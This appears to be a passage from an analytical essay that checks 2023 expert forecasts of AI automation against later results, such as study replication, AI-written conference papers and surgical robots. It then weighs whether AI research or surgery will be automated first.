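Shop work includes finding the right size, noticing that a customer is confused, tidying clothes left in a fitting room and calming someone who wants a refund. Chatbots can plausibly do some of the talking, but not the handling of goods. A machine salesperson would need to do both, and the hardest part could be doing so for less than a fairly low-paid worker costs.

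### Task forecasts and what has happened

Some of the narrower tasks in the 2023 survey are closer to a verdict than the jobs. Three belong to AI research and one to shop work:

| Task in the 2023 survey | 50% year | Closest result | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open-source language model | By 2028 | OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a model had helped to train a smaller one | How much people contributed |
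| Fold laundry like a median clothing store employee | By 2033 | Robots have folded laundry in companies' demonstrations | Whether they are as fast and reliable as shop staff |
| Replicate a machine learning study | About 2035 | Models can reproduce nearly all the results in a set of published studies | Whether they could do it without the original code |
| Write a paper that a leading conference could accept | About 2042 | ACL, a leading conference on language processing, reportedly accepted a largely automated paper in 2025 | Whether AI could do it without people's help |

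CORE-Bench tests whether AI systems can replicate studies. Anthropic reports that they went from reproducing about 20% of the results in 2024 to nearly all of them fifteen months later. This makes the forecast of 2035 look too late, but the test doesn't prove it, because it gives the system the code and data behind each paper. A system that had only the paper would have to write the code itself, which is often most of the work.

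The paper accepted by ACL came from a system called Zochi, but Kirgis and colleagues note that people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. The survey allowed no human input after the research question. Acceptance is also a weak test, because conference decisions depend partly on luck. NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in another round. Developers can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. If each of 20 papers independently has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

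AI may already be able to write an acceptable paper if one success in many attempts is enough, but probably not if it has to succeed reliably. The survey's phrase "could accept" allows either reading. Even if reliability is required, 2042 now seems late, since agents could already do the engineering part of the task in 2026.

The forecasts for whole jobs may not be equally far off. In 2026, a forecast with a 50% year of 2035 or 2042 is already too late if the task has become feasible, but if it hasn't, the forecast may still be right or even too early. Looking only at the tasks AI has already mastered will therefore always make experts seem too cautious. A 50% year also leaves an even chance of the task becoming feasible earlier, so we should expect some early successes among 39 tasks. A fairer check would take all the tasks with 50% years before the end of 2026 and count how many AI could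 do in time.

Experts sometimes underestimate AI's progress on tasks, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems to have done with software, but they do not necessarily underestimate its progress on whole projects, let alone whole jobs.

Before running their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what the agents would manage. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, which did not happen. The group's median estimate of the chance that the agents would write an acceptable paper was only 30%, and both papers failed. The collaborators had underestimated the agents' engineering but rightly expected judgement to be a problem, and an acceptable paper required both. Two papers are too few to show that 30% was a good estimate, but they do show how an expert can misjudge most parts of a task and still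 predict the overall result.

Forecasts for tasks are evidence about the forecasts for jobs only if the tasks include the hardest parts of the job. Replicating a study is not the hardest part of AI research, and it is unclear whether folding clothes is the hardest part of selling them. The late date forecast for automating AI researchers would be much more doubtful if AI could reliably choose and carry out good research projects.

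### Whether AI researcher still looks later than surgeon

The best reason to think that surgeons will now be automated after AI researchers is that software can be improved much faster than surgical robots can. Raj reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Each of their attempts can provide lessons for the next. By contrast, Yee and colleagues tested their robot on four rabbits in one day.

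Surgical robots are also hard to test without real tissue. Yee and colleagues compared versions of their system by how well they predicted a surgeon's recorded movements and how often they pushed dangerously hard in a simulator. As they let more of the vision model adapt during training, predictions got slightly better, but the share of dangerous episodes rose from 6% to 69%. The version that predicted best was therefore one of the most dangerous. Practice on dead rabbits did not help much once the system had enough data from live ones. If other operations are similar, developers will need many trials on living animals and eventually on patients, which are slow however good the software is.

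There is also a good case that AI research will still be automated later than surgery. Many operations follow a known sequence of steps towards a clear goal, so engineers can teach machines to do them one at a time. Research has no such sequence, and even the experts who know a question best can disagree about whether an answer is interesting. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time as agents take over the rest. If so, the share of research that AI leads could rise from 26% to 95% while the job remains far from fully automatable.

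The survey's definition also doesn't specify which tools the human workers have. An AI system might easily beat a researcher from 2023 and still do worse than a researcher from 2026 who supervises a dozen AI agents. If the comparison is with the better-equipped researcher, each improvement in AI raises the researcher's performance as well as the machine's. The same could happen in surgery, but surgeons don't yet have tools that do most of an operation for them.

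On balance, surgery now looks likely to be automated later than research. Surgeons need judgement as well as manual skill, for example to decide whether to operate and what to do when an organ is not where it should be. Machines with enough judgement for research could probably make many of these decisions too, but someone would still have to build a robot that could carry them out safely. The argument fails if surgical judgement is much easier to automate than research judgement, which is possible because surgeons often see similar cases, while researchers are supposed to do something new.

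The available evidence can't settle this, because the two fields measure different things. Companies report how much research their staff delegate to AI, and surgical teams report whether a robot completed part of a procedure on a few animals. Neither measure shows how far machines are from doing the whole job better and more cheaply than people. Researchers could test whether agents' research judgement is improving by repeating the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues every year, with dozens of papers and without telling the graders which ones a machine wrote. A comparable test in surgery would have robots carry out entire operations on live animals, including deciding when to continue or stop, with a surgeon present only to take over in an emergency.
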